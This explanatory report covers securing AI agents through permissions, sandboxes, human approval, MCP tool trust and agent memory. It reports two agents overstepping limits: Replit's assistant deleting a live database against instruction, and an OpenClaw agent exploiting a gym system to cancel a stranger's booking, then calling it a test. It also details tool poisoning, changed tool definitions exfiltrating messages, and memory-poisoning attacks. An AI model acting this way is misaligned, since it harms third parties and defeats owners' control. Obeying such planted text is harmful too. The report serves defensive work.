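A short list of tools also gives little protection if one of them can do many things. A tool that runs commands, for example, is much broader than one that only pays approved invoices. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM attacked two commercial agent products in 2025 to find their weaknesses, and reported the results in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026). One product diagnosed software faults and could run commands from an approved list. Its developers had excluded commands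 they considered dangerous and blocked risky options by looking for particular text. The testers still managed to run programs of their own choosing, because some approved commands could do far more than the developers had realised.

Detailed permission lists can also become too complicated to manage. Eykholt and colleagues examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can operate its user's computer. It has separate permission lists for the whole system, each agent, each session and each tool, with complex rules about which list takes priority. They warn that users who find the lists hard to understand may make mistakes or weaken the protection. An automated audit may miss such errors, since the settings can be valid and still differ from what the user intended.

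### Permissions that change with the task

If an agent that does several jobs has a fixed list of tools, the list has to cover all of those jobs, so the agent has more access than it needs during any one of them. The alternative is to give it permissions for each task and remove them when the task ends. The furniture maker's agent could then have the payment tool while settling an invoice, but only read-only tools while answering a supplier's question about a due date.

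Researchers have built several systems that do this or something similar. According to Parkinson and colleagues, Progent narrows an agent's permissions automatically but widens them only with approval. MiniScope is a least-privilege framework for authorising tool calls, and AgenTRIM aims to reduce the risk that an agent's tools create. Yang and colleagues group both with systems that control privileges from outside the model. Such systems can block a broad tool even if the model tends to choose it, whereas further training is meant to change that tendency.

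Predicting what access a task will require is difficult. An agent with too little access cannot finish the task, while an attacker can use any access the task doesn't need. Zhu and Wang's short-lived certificates involve the same trade-off.

In October 2026 Parkinson and colleagues proposed *elastic least privilege*, which lets an agent request more access as it works. It has these parts:

1. The agent always holds a small baseline of permissions, which costs it nothing.
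2. The agent's owner sets an outer limit on what else it may request.
3. The agent receives each extra permission as a lease that expires. In the proposal's example, a lease to read lasts up to 60 minutes and a lease to write up to 20.
4. Leases use up a budget that refills over time. If the budget runs out, the agent loses all its extra permissions.
5. A ceiling forbids certain combinations of permissions, such as all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, however much budget remains.

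The cost per minute of the leases is s × Σ(h × w), summed over every extra permission the agent holds. The weight w reflects a permission's power and might be 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering a system. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The multiplier s equals 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already contains. For the Rule of Two's three properties, s is 1.5 when the session has one and 3 when it has two, and the ceiling blocks the session from gaining the third.

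Suppose an agent has to repair a fault in a public repository. Permission to read the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Permission to read and write uses 12, because writing to a public repository adds a second property and (1 + 3) × 3 = 12. An agent that held both permissions for 20 minutes would use 240 units. If it held only the read permission for six minutes, then both for another six, and then gave them back, it would use 93, including a small addition for the second request.

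The model can see these prices before it chooses a tool, which Parkinson and colleagues consider the main novelty. Nobody has yet tested whether the prices affect models' choices. The figures come from a short simulation with settings chosen for illustration. The ceiling and the budget do not rely on the model to comply, because a separate program issues and withdraws the permissions.

Elastic least privilege is better suited to varied work than to payments. Under the Rule of Two, a session that had read a supplier's email and looked up bank details could not then make a payment. Giving up the earlier permissions would not help, because what the agent has read stays in its context. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that this blocks some legitimate work, and suggest that the owner approve each exception or that a trusted step clean the data and pass it to a separate session. The budget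 also limits how long an agent holds a permission, but an agent can send a fraudulent payment in seconds. They therefore recommend forbidding actions whose misuse cannot be undone, or requiring approval each time.

### Broad tools inside a sandbox

For some tasks, a company can't list in advance every program an agent will need to run. An agent that analyses unfamiliar spreadsheets, for example, may need to write and run a new program for each one. The company can instead let the agent run any program in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, and control only what goes in and out. Eykholt and colleagues recommend treating all code that an agent runs as untrusted, restricting the files it can reach, and allowing outside connections only to named addresses.

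Their tests show that a company can easily overestimate how well its systems are isolated. Both commercial products ran in containers, a common way to keep programs apart on a shared computer. After taking control of the first product, the testers could reach cloud storage holding copies of code from other repositories. The second product, a platform on which customers built their own agents, used containers that allowed unrestricted outside connections and held sensitive internal information. Data from one session could also remain available in later ones.

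The team behind the first product had assumed that its cloud systems were secure enough because they already hosted ordinary applications. Monitoring did not flag the attack because the activity came from a trusted internal service. The two products show that a container adequate for a fixed program may not contain an agent that runs new code, but they are too few to show how common such weaknesses are.

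Even a well-built sandbox controls only what happens inside it. The furniture maker's payments have to go through a connection that the sandbox allows, and a fraudulent payment would go through the same connection. Closing connections may also prevent the agent from checking a supplier's website or downloading a program it needs.

A company can use different limits for different parts of the process. The furniture maker could let its agent analyse suppliers' spreadsheets in a sandbox with no outside connections, and give it only a few narrow tools for orders and payments. A fixed list of tools is the best starting point for accounts payable because the work is predictable. Setting permissions for each task becomes more useful as an agent takes on more kinds of work, and a sandbox is hard to avoid once the agent writes programs.

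### Permissions that combine across agents

Limits that look sensible for each agent can be dangerous in combination. For instance, an agent with no access to money may have the authority to approve another agent's payments. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) proposes a way to find such combinations before a company deploys the agents. Least autonomy concerns the influence that agents have on one another, which distinguishes it from OWASP's similarly named least agency.

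Parisel arranges a company's systems in a tree, with the whole company at the top, then divisions, departments and teams. The distance between two actions is F × 2^−(2D+1). D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both systems, with the whole company at 0, and F rises from 1 to 2 with the systems' sensitivity. In Parisel's example, F is 1.75 for the most sensitive pairs. Two such systems are 0.014 apart if they are in the same finance team, 0.219 apart if one is in finance and the other in engineering, and 0.875 apart if their only common unit is the whole company.

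The method then treats one agent as able to influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. It keeps only the links between agents whose permissions are far enough apart to meet a threshold the company sets. Finally, it searches the remaining links for risky patterns.

The pattern that matters most for approvals is *decision manipulation*, in which an agent that needs permission can influence the agent that grants it. In Parisel's example, one agent writes evidence for a review, and a second reads it and decides whether to give the first agent access. Each agent's permissions look reasonable separately. The furniture maker would have the same problem if one agent summarised invoices and another approved payments based on the summaries. A hidden instruction in an invoice could affect both the summary and the approval, even though different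 agents handle them.

The six agencies recommend approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by a person as well when the stakes are high. But several agents that read the same invoice may all make the same mistake, so their agreement provides less assurance than the same number of independent approvals would.

Parisel's work is theoretical and uses an invented company as its example, so it does not show how often such combinations cause harm. To be cautious, it assumes that influence can run both ways between any agents that exchange messages, and that an agent might exploit every permission its influence can reach. A company that set a low threshold could therefore receive many warnings about harmless arrangements.

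### Which actions need a person's approval

Companies need firm limits on an agent's actions even when there is no attacker. In July 2025, Replit's assistant deleted a live database despite an instruction not to. That instruction was only text in the model's context. The assistant could not have deleted the database on its own if its account had lacked permission to do so, or if the database had held the command until a person confirmed it.

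The second began in August 2026, when an Australian called Andrew asked an OpenClaw agent to book gym classes, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026). The agent found a way to book classes several weeks further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent discovered that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person in first place. It told Andrew that it had done this as a test.

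Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that Andrew asked the agent to move him up, not just whether it could. Neither that article nor Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* says he asked it to remove a stranger. Information Age reports that when he told the agent to put the person back, it replied that it could not.

Almost anyone would consider booking a gym class low-risk, so a company that classifies only whole tasks could miss a danger like this. The harm came from one action within the task, cancelling another person's place. A tool that could only make or cancel Andrew's own bookings would have prevented it. Sandboxing the agent's code would not have helped if the sandbox allowed the connection to the gym that the agent needed.

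In a notice about the incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) stressed that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it. The agency recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly those that may affect other users or outside services, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026).

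The joint guidance from May says that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. The gym case supports this rule, because an agent that mistakes a real cancellation for a test may not ask for it. The request for approval should also come from a system that the agent does not control. For the furniture maker, the payment system would hold the transfer until an employee confirmed it, whether or not the agent thought approval was necessary.

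The guidance gives examples of actions that need approval, such as resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. It also recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, since the logs may be the only evidence of what the agent did. In accounts payable, the equivalent actions would include the first payment to a new supplier, any change of bank details and payments above a set amount. A small payment to a known account for a matched order could go ahead without approval.

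A company can also reduce the need for approval by making actions easier to undo. The furniture maker could have its agent schedule every payment for the next afternoon, so that staff have the morning to cancel mistakes. A database could keep deleted records for 30 days before erasing them. These delays would sometimes be inconvenient, but staff would not have to approve each action.

### When people approve by habit

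Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests, according to Parkinson and colleagues. A high approval rate is often a sign that people are clicking without reading, but it doesn't prove it, because a perfectly careful person would approve 99.9% of requests if one in a thousand were harmful. A better measure is how often people approve harmful requests. Parkinson and colleagues propose studies that would measure this and record how long each decision takes.

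Even a careful reviewer can approve an attack. The developers of the first product that Eykholt and colleagues tested treated a user who marked a fault report for the agent as "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But an attacker could put instructions in the report that the model would read and the normal display would not show, so a user could study the report closely and still set off the attack by approving it. The approval also covered actions that the agent had not yet chosen.

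Parkinson and colleagues suggest basing the explanation shown to the approver on facts from a trusted system, such as the task and the permissions requested. The agent's own explanation is unreliable because hidden instructions can influence it. For a payment, the screen could show the account number from the supplier's record, the unpaid part of the order and the date the bank details last changed. An employee who saw only the agent's summary might be told that a fraudulent invoice was routine.

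Another proposal is to group approval requests. In one simulation, hidden instructions lead an agent to seek access to private repositories one after another while it is supposed to be summarising public issues. Instead of 22 separate prompts, the owner receives one request for 22 private repositories, which is much easier to recognise as wrong. Grouping works less well when most requests are legitimate, because someone who approves fifty payments together may miss the fraudulent one.

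Another remedy is to ask for approval less often. Policy checks like those in FIDES and classifiers like the one in Anthropic's auto mode can make this possible. Parkinson and colleagues caution that attackers can also subvert language models that act as monitors. A classifier is therefore a reasonable replacement for approval of minor actions but a weak one for large payments.

Requiring approval only for riskier payments could save time and allow more careful checks. Suppose the furniture maker's agent drafts 200 payments a day and an employee spends one minute checking each. This takes more than three hours, and a minute is too short to telephone anyone. If only the 5% that involve a new supplier, changed bank details or a large sum need approval, the employee can spend fifteen minutes on each of those ten payments and finish in two and a half hours. The company can test whether the checks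 work by adding a few fake invoices to the queue and counting how many the employee approves.

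## Whether tool descriptions and connections can be trusted

Limits on an agent's tools work as intended only if each tool does what its definition describes. A company can be fairly sure of this for tools it writes and runs itself. When someone else runs the tool, the definition is text from outside the company that the model reads before it acts, and its author can change it at any time. Simple software can detect such changes, but the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the usual way to connect agents to outside tools, does not include this check.

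### How an agent finds its tools

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 and donated it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI, Google and most major AI coding tools also use it. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported that the main software kits for building with MCP were being downloaded nearly half a billion times a month.

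MCP divides the work between a client, which is part of the agent's software, and servers, which are programs that each offer one or more tools. The current specification, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes the exchange:

1. The client sends the server a request for its list of tools.
2. The server returns a definition of each tool, with its name, a description and the format of its arguments.
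3. The agent's software adds these definitions to the model's context.
4. The model reads them, chooses a tool and writes the arguments. The client sends this call to the server.
5. The server runs the tool and returns the result, which the client passes to the model.

Suppose the furniture maker wants its agent to confirm that wood has arrived before it pays for it, and connects the agent to a tracking tool run by a haulage company. In simplified form, the definition might be:

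```
name:         track_delivery
description:  Returns the status of a delivery.
arguments:    order_number (integer, required)
```

The furniture maker's programmers did not have to write any code for this tool. That convenience is the main attraction of MCP, and it depends on the model relying on the haulage company's text without checking it.

### Why a description can act as an instruction

A model reads a tool's description as part of its context, next to the company's own instructions, so it may act on an odd sentence that a programmer reading the documentation could ignore. If the haulage company's description also contained an instruction to include suppliers' bank details in each request, the model might follow it. Security researchers call this tool poisoning, a term that Glasp's *MCP Security in 2026* traces to the security company Invariant Labs in April 2025.

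A poisoned invoice affects the task in which the agent reads it, but a poisoned tool definition is in the context from the start of every task for which the tool is available, even if the agent never calls the tool. The definition can also get past defences designed for poisoned invoices, including CaMeL, because the planning model has to read tool definitions.

Developers should treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, according to the November 2025 version of the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025). This is sound advice, but the model needs some description to use a tool, so a company cannot hide the untrusted ones and leave nothing in their place. It has to decide which servers to trust or write the descriptions itself.

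Tool descriptions can distort an agent's choices even when nobody intends an attack. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, which gives software sellers a commercial reason to call their tools the fastest or most reliable. The agencies recommend writing all descriptions in a consistent format, without persuasive language. The furniture maker could limit each description to what the tool does, what information it needs, what it returns and whether it changes anything. It can use this format for its own tools, but for an outside tool it would have to replace the seller's text.

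Tool names can also be misleading. The agencies describe "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool under a legitimate tool's name or a similar one. Under the MCP specification, a tool's name should be unique only within its own server, so two servers can both offer a tool called `search`. The specification recommends that clients add a server identifier to each tool name. It warns against using the server's self-reported name as that identifier, since two servers may have the same one.

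The same caution applies to optional labels called annotations, which can describe a tool as, for example, read-only or able to destroy data. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) discusses the uses and limits of these labels. An agent's software could use them to approve calls to read-only tools automatically and ask a person about destructive ones. But the server writes its own labels, so a malicious server can label a destructive tool read-only. The specification requires clients to distrust annotations from servers they do not trust, so the labels are most useful with trusted servers, where the danger is lowest.

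### When a definition changes after approval

Invariant Labs demonstrated that a tool's description can change after a user has accepted it. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) published in May 2026, describes the case. An agent was connected to both a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's description was harmless when the user installed the server. After its second use, the server replaced the description with one that led the agent to expose the user's WhatsApp messages, without notice or approval.

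The agent already had legitimate access to the WhatsApp messages, and the malicious server's text influenced how the agent used that access. The server did not have to break into WhatsApp or steal a password. This is the confused deputy problem again, with a tool's author in place of the dishonest supplier. A company therefore cannot judge an outside tool only by what that tool can do. A delivery tracker with no access to money may still influence an agent that has a payment tool.

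The NSA found that a server that a user has already approved can often gain new abilities or access to more data without fresh approval. Users often do not learn of these changes, harmless or not. Many are legitimate bug fixes or new features.

Under the current specification, a server's list of tools may change over time. A server that supports change notifications should notify subscribed clients when the list changes, but the notification contains no details, so the client has to request the list again. The specification forbids a server from varying its tools between connections, although it may vary them according to a user's permissions. This rule makes servers that follow it easier to check, but a malicious server can ignore it, just as it can change a description without sending a notification.

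### How large and how secure the supply of tools is

Companies can choose from a great many outside tools. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 public MCP tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads. Tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse, rose from 27% to 65% of use over the period. Stein estimated use from downloads of 3,854 servers and did not observe whether anyone ran the tools afterwards.

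Stein's count measures how many tools exist, not how many are unsafe. Its most relevant finding for trust is that the share of new servers with signs of help from AI coding agents rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. AI-written code is not necessarily less secure, but coding agents can help people add tools faster than they can be reviewed.

*A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram and Dalle Lucca Tosi, 2026) examined 33,319 MCP projects on GitHub and found that 93.7% used the protocol to build something else. Only 6.3% analysed, evaluated, extended or secured the protocol itself, and the study does not give a separate figure for security.

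The NSA's examples of actual weaknesses include familiar software faults. Some open-source agents passed unchecked arguments to simple tools, which let attackers run commands. MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers, had a flaw, fixed in version 0.14.1, that let attackers run code on the tester's computer. The NSA also found that many MCP systems have no authentication and that many popular servers are no longer maintained. These examples don't establish how often such weaknesses cause harm.

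### Approved lists, fixed versions and fingerprints

A company's most basic protection is its own registry, a list of the servers and tools its agents may use. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend an approved list that names versions as well as tools, with regular checks that each is still secure. The NSA advises putting outside servers through the company's strictest code review. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an extension that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project now describes as stable, lets a company decide centrally which servers its staff can connect to.

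A public registry gives much less assurance. According to Real Python (2026), the official MCP registry verifies publishers by checking that they control a GitHub account or an internet domain, but it does not require signed code. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* reports that 9 of 11 marketplaces accepted a malicious server without review. OX Security sells software security products and the sample is small, but the result is a good reason not to treat a public listing as approval.

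Fixing the version is most effective for a server that the company runs on its own computers, because the company can keep the exact code it reviewed and decide when to update it. That protection is incomplete if the server loads other packages while it runs, a danger the agencies point out. With a remote server, the company controls neither the code nor the timing of updates. The NSA therefore prefers local servers for private data. But malicious code could do more damage on the company's own machines, so the NSA also recommends isolating local servers in a sandbox.

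For a remote server, the company can at least fix the definition. A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a program calculates from a piece of text. Changing even one character of the text produces a different fingerprint. The furniture maker could use it as follows:

1. Someone reviews the definition of the delivery tracker and approves it.
2. A program puts the definition's fields in a fixed order, calculates the fingerprint and stores it where the agent cannot change it.
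3. Each time the client receives the list of tools, the program calculates the fingerprint again before the model sees the definition.
4. If the fingerprint differs, the program withholds the tool and shows a reviewer the old and new text side by side.

The fingerprint should cover everything in the definition that reaches the model, including argument names and descriptions. Servers can also supply general instructions on how to use their tools, which the MCP project's blog calls a user manual for the model. A program that checked only the tool definitions would miss changes to these instructions.

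This check would have caught the changed description in the WhatsApp demonstration, but it requires people to spend time reviewing legitimate changes. A company with 40 outside tools that each change four times a year would review about three changes a week. That is manageable, but reviewers could begin to approve changes by habit if there were many more. A short list of tools therefore makes fresh approval more reliable and less work.

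The company can avoid many of these reviews by writing its own description of each outside tool and giving the model only that. Changes to the seller's wording would then never reach the model. Someone would still have to check changes to the tool's arguments and keep the description accurate when the tool's behaviour changed.

None of these checks covers what the tool does when the agent calls it. The haulage company could leave the tool's definition unchanged and start returning false delivery dates or results that contain hidden instructions. The specification also recommends passing a tool's error messages to the model so that the model can correct its mistakes, which gives the server another way to put text into the context. The company running the agent has to treat all of this text as untrusted, even when it comes from an approved tool.

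### What the specification requires

The MCP specification separates requirements for developers from recommendations. The 28 July 2026 version has strict rules for access tokens but few for tool definitions.

| Control | What the specification provides | What the company has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions and fingerprints | A tool definition has no field for a version, fingerprint or signature | A stored copy or fingerprint of each approved definition |
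| Fresh approval after a change | Servers that support notifications should announce changes to the list | A rule that blocks a changed tool until someone approves it |
| Human control of calls | A person should be able to refuse a tool call | A decision on which calls to hold |
| Control of access to servers | Optional | A requirement for it on every server that handles private data |
| Tokens for one server | Clients must name the intended server, and servers must reject tokens meant for others | A token-issuing system that supports this |
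| Logging | Clients should log tool use | Rules on what to record and how long to keep it |
| Gateways | Web requests must show the type of request and the tool's name in their headers | The gateway and its rules |

Even the strict rules depend on developers following them. The NSA quotes the protocol's documentation: "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." The specification gives honest developers a checklist, but a company cannot assume a server is safe just because it uses MCP.

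The next version is due on 30 March 2027. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, updated on 16 November, does not list signed tool definitions among its priorities, although the project may add other work. One planned feature would let clients discover tools as needed instead of loading the full list at the start. This would help agents with hundreds of tools, but definitions could then arrive mid-task, after the agent has read untrusted content, so a company would need to check fingerprints then too.

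### Connections, tokens and gateways

Reviewing a tool's definition does little good if the agent connects to an impostor. HTTPS lets a client check that it has reached the intended domain. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend mutual authentication, in which the agent and the service each prove their identity with a certificate. This also protects the service from anyone posing as the agent.

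The NSA adds that encrypting the connection does not prove where each message came from. MCP has no built-in way to detect changes made to a message before it enters the encrypted connection or after it leaves. The NSA suggests signing sensitive messages and giving them an expiry time, so that an attacker who copied a payment request could not resend it later.

Access tokens need a different protection. A token is a string that gives whoever presents it permission to use a service. If the furniture maker's agent sent the delivery tracker a token that also worked for the accounts system, a malicious tracker could use it to read the accounts. To prevent this, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the client to name the intended server when it requests a token, and each server to refuse tokens issued for another. Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced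 the rule for clients in June 2025 to stop malicious servers from obtaining tokens.

The specification also forbids token passthrough, in which a server forwards the client's token to another service. If the tracker needs information from a warehouse system, it must get a separate token for that system. The July 2026 version added a check on who issued an authorisation, because an attacker who controlled one issuer could otherwise trick a client into handing over a code or token from a legitimate issuer.

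These rules are among the strongest parts of the specification, but they do not apply to local servers that communicate directly with the client on the same computer. Those servers are supposed to take their credentials from their environment, according to Model Context Protocol. The rules also control only where a token works, so they would not have prevented the WhatsApp demonstration, in which the agent used its own valid access to the right server.

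A gateway is a program that sits between the agents and the servers, so a company can log and filter all calls in one place without relying on each server. Since July 2026, web requests have had to name the tool in a header, which a gateway can read without opening the rest of the message. The furniture maker's gateway could therefore block calls to any tool not in the company's registry. But it would have to read the message itself to check an account number, because the specification advises against putting sensitive values in headers.

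The NSA recommends logging every call with its exact arguments and the identities involved, along with fingerprints of the results where feasible. It also suggests filtering outgoing connections, which could stop an agent from sending data to an unapproved address. But it warns that gateways designed for MCP are still immature and that companies should use them with caution. A network gateway also misses calls to local servers when those calls don't cross the network.

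No single standard defines how a gateway should behave. *The Official MCP 2026 Roadmap Names the Enterprise Gaps* (Dumbris, 2026) reported that the MCP project planned to handle gateways and audit trails through optional extensions instead of the core protocol. A company that buys a gateway should therefore test which calls reach it and what it records.

### What a signature can prove

Publishers could sign each tool definition with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key could then check that the definition came from that publisher and that nobody had altered it since. This would protect a company if an attacker replaced a definition in a public registry or changed it on the way to the client. It would also make squatting harder, since an impostor could copy a tool's name but not its publisher's signature.

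A signature can show that a new tool description comes from the same publisher, but not that the publisher is honest. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the malicious server supplied both the harmless description and the harmful one, so its operator could have validly signed both. Comparing the new description's fingerprint with that of the version the user approved would have revealed the change.

If a company's software accepts any update with a valid signature, the company saves its reviewers' time but relies on the publisher staying honest and on nobody stealing the publisher's key. If the software also requires an approved fingerprint, a dishonest publisher or a key thief would still have to get the new text past a reviewer.

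A signed definition can also be an inaccurate or incomplete account of the code behind it. The delivery tracker's description could correctly say that the tool returns a delivery's status but omit that the server keeps a copy of every request. The company would need to inspect the server's code to discover the copying, or limit what the agent sends to contain it. Even an honest publisher can sign a careless or persuasive description.

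Signed records of tool calls have a similar limit. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a design called Confidential MCP, in which a policy check runs inside a protected part of a computer and produces a signed record of each call. Others can then verify which check ran, but the foundation says this does not prove the policy was the right one. It also cites an attack that extracted keys from such protected hardware using equipment that cost less than $1,000, although the attacker needed physical access to the machine. The foundation says verifiable evidence "narrows the set of parties you have to trust", but users still have to trust someone.

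### Who is responsible

MCP's designers, the registries and the companies that deploy agents disagree about who should prevent these problems. The dispute became public in April 2026 over the way MCP starts local servers. The client runs a command from its settings to start the server, then exchanges messages with it on the same computer. If an attacker can change that command, the client may run the attacker's program.

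OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this a critical vulnerability in the design of MCP itself and estimated that it exposed up to 200,000 servers. One of its examples involved Windsurf, a program for writing software with AI. TechTalks' *Anthropic's MCP vulnerability* (2026) reports that a malicious website could lead Windsurf's assistant to change its own MCP settings, and that Windsurf then ran the new command without asking the developer.

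Anthropic declined to change the protocol. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* quotes a reply in which Anthropic called the design "a secure default". It also quotes a reply from LangChain, which makes software for building agents, saying that the application's author is responsible for checking untrusted input. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* cautions that Anthropic's fuller position is known only through OX Security, and that the only word Anthropic had said on the record was "expected". TechTalks explains that the general argument is about flexibility, since a universal standard would be less useful if it restricted what developers could run.

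There is a reasonable case for that position. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* summarises a reply from ARMO Security, which argued that starting a local server is no more dangerous than installing an ordinary software package and teams should examine both with the same care. Patch Day Alert also advises readers to treat OX Security's totals as estimates. According to flyingpenguin, OX Security confirmed the weakness on 7,374 public servers, less than 4% of its estimate of 200,000.

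OX Security's best argument is that when a shared design has a weakness, every developer who uses it has to deal with that weakness separately. VentureBeat reports that the research led to more than ten entries rated high or critical in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, across products from different developers. When that many developers make the same mistake, a safer default would probably prevent more harm than another warning. The NSA takes a similar view and calls for clearer specifications and better testing tools as well as careful programming.

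The dispute is about commands that start servers, but the same division of work makes sense for tool definitions. The protocol's maintainers could add standard fields for versions and signatures, so that companies don't each have to invent their own. Registries could review what they list and remove malicious tools quickly. Only the furniture maker can decide whether a delivery tracker should share an agent with a payment tool, because only it knows what its agent can reach and how much a mistake would cost. Until the maintainers and registries do more, the furniture maker also has to do much of their work itself, or connect its payments agent only to servers it runs.

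## What an agent should be allowed to remember

An agent that pays invoices needs little memory of its own, because the company already keeps the important facts, such as suppliers' bank details, in systems with their own controls. Memory is more useful in varied work, where an agent can learn from earlier tasks, but it needs rules enforced by software outside the model. In several tests from 2026, agents saved nearly all the false information that attackers had put in emails and documents. The rate at which they later acted on it varied widely, and was usually lower when the memory already held plenty of genuine material.

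### Context, memory and shared documents

Besides the context of the current task and its own persistent memory, an agent may search a document store that several agents or employees share, such as a folder of contracts and payment rules. People usually write those documents, whereas the agent writes most of its own memory. The two are harder to distinguish if the agent can add to the shared documents or if several users share one memory.

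*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides persistent memory into facts, records of past tasks and reusable procedures. It describes four ways an entry can be saved. A text may tell the agent to save something, or the agent's standing instructions may tell it to keep anything useful. The software may condense a long context into notes. Some agents also turn a finished job into a procedure. Only the first requires a command in the text, so a filter that looks for commands can miss the other three.

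### How a false bank detail spreads

Suppose a fraudster emails the furniture maker in March to say that Hartley Timber has changed banks. No payment is due yet, so the agent saves a note of the new account number. In April a genuine invoice arrives from Hartley. The agent starts a new task, finds its note and writes the false number into the payment.

On a single invoice, the false number would have put one payment at risk. In memory, it puts every later payment to Hartley at risk, and the fraudster does not have to send anything else. In March the agent could see that the number came from an email, but in April the number appears without its source and looks like the company's own information. If the purchasing team's assistant shares this memory, an employee who asks for Hartley's bank details will also get the false number. A payment tool that accepts only the account number in the supplier's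 record would block the April payment, unless that employee had already copied the false number into the record.

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested a similar case, in which an email falsely says that a colleague's address has changed. They ran 16 scenarios, five times each, on five memory systems and four models. Each agent already had memories of a simulated working week. The agents stored about 98% of the false entries, and about 60% of attacks changed what the agent did later. The researchers also asked ChatGPT to look for hidden instructions in the attackers' messages. It caught 85% of the messages worded as orders but only 6% of those worded as facts or polite requests.

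A model's resistance to hidden instructions within a single task is weak evidence that its memory is safe. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) found that leading agents remained vulnerable to attacks that span several requests, even when few attacks within a single request succeeded.

### What the experiments measured

In early experiments, researchers assumed conditions that favoured the attacker. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, attacked agents for driving, answering questions and handling health records. They assumed that the attacker could write directly to the agent's memory or document store, and that the user's request would contain a trigger phrase. Although fewer than one entry in a thousand was poisoned, the agents retrieved poisoned entries 82% of the time and the attack achieved its aim 63% of the time.

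Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed that an attacker does not need such access. In their attack, MINJA, the attacker is an ordinary user who shares the agent's memory with the victim. The attacker sent 10 or 15 requests for each target. On average, 98.2% of these requests planted a false record, and 76.8% of the victim's later requests then went wrong in the way the attacker intended.

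The memories in that experiment started empty or with four records, and ordinary requests from other users added more during the test. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary requests from 25 to 100, the attack success rate on one set of health records fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. The rate stayed above 80% on another set of health records and in online shopping.

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a much steeper fall. MINJA succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini with two attack requests and an empty memory, but less than 7% of the time when the memory already held six genuine entries, two of them about the targeted patient. The test covered only one pair of patients, so the size of the fall may not carry over to other systems, but the result shows how much testing with an empty memory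 can exaggerate the danger.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest test, which compares memory systems on a current model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers ran sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks and added one poisoned passage to one tool's output during the first task. They then counted the sequences in which the agent pursued the attacker's aim in at least one later task. In some runs, another model had tuned the passage to the memory system. In others, the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations.

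| Memory system | Empty memory, untuned attack | Empty memory, tuned attack | After about 50 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 45.7% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Memora | 38.7% | 66.7% | 45.2% |
| Graphiti | 24.7% | 30.1% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 16.7% | 50.5% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 14.5% | 39.8% | 21.8% |

The last column uses a different mix of tasks, so it does not isolate the effect of a fuller memory. When the mix was kept the same, filling the memory first reduced the retrieval of poisoned entries in all five systems. It also reduced the share of later tasks affected, to at most 5.3%. The risk is therefore likely to be highest when an agent is new, which is also when its owners know least about its normal behaviour.

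False entries can keep causing harm long after they are planted. *After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in a personal assistant. The share of attacks that planted an entry in memory ranged from 8.3% for GPT-5.4 to 66.7% for Qwen3-235B. The entries went on causing harm at a roughly steady rate over five later sessions. Each of those sessions began with essentially the same memory, so the result shows that the agents did not correct themselves, but it does not show what happens as genuine entries accumulate. In the longer sequences that Yang and colleagues ran, the effect of false entries weakened over time in four of the five memory systems.

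### Recommendations that companies planted

Ordinary businesses already try to influence what AI assistants remember. In February, Microsoft (2026) described websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opened the user's AI assistant with a prepared request for a summary, plus an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different examples from 31 companies in links that people had received by email. Free software for making such buttons helped the practice spread.

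Microsoft counted the attempts but not how many succeeded. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour reported earlier. Its account therefore shows that companies want to plant such entries, but not how many purchases the entries influenced.

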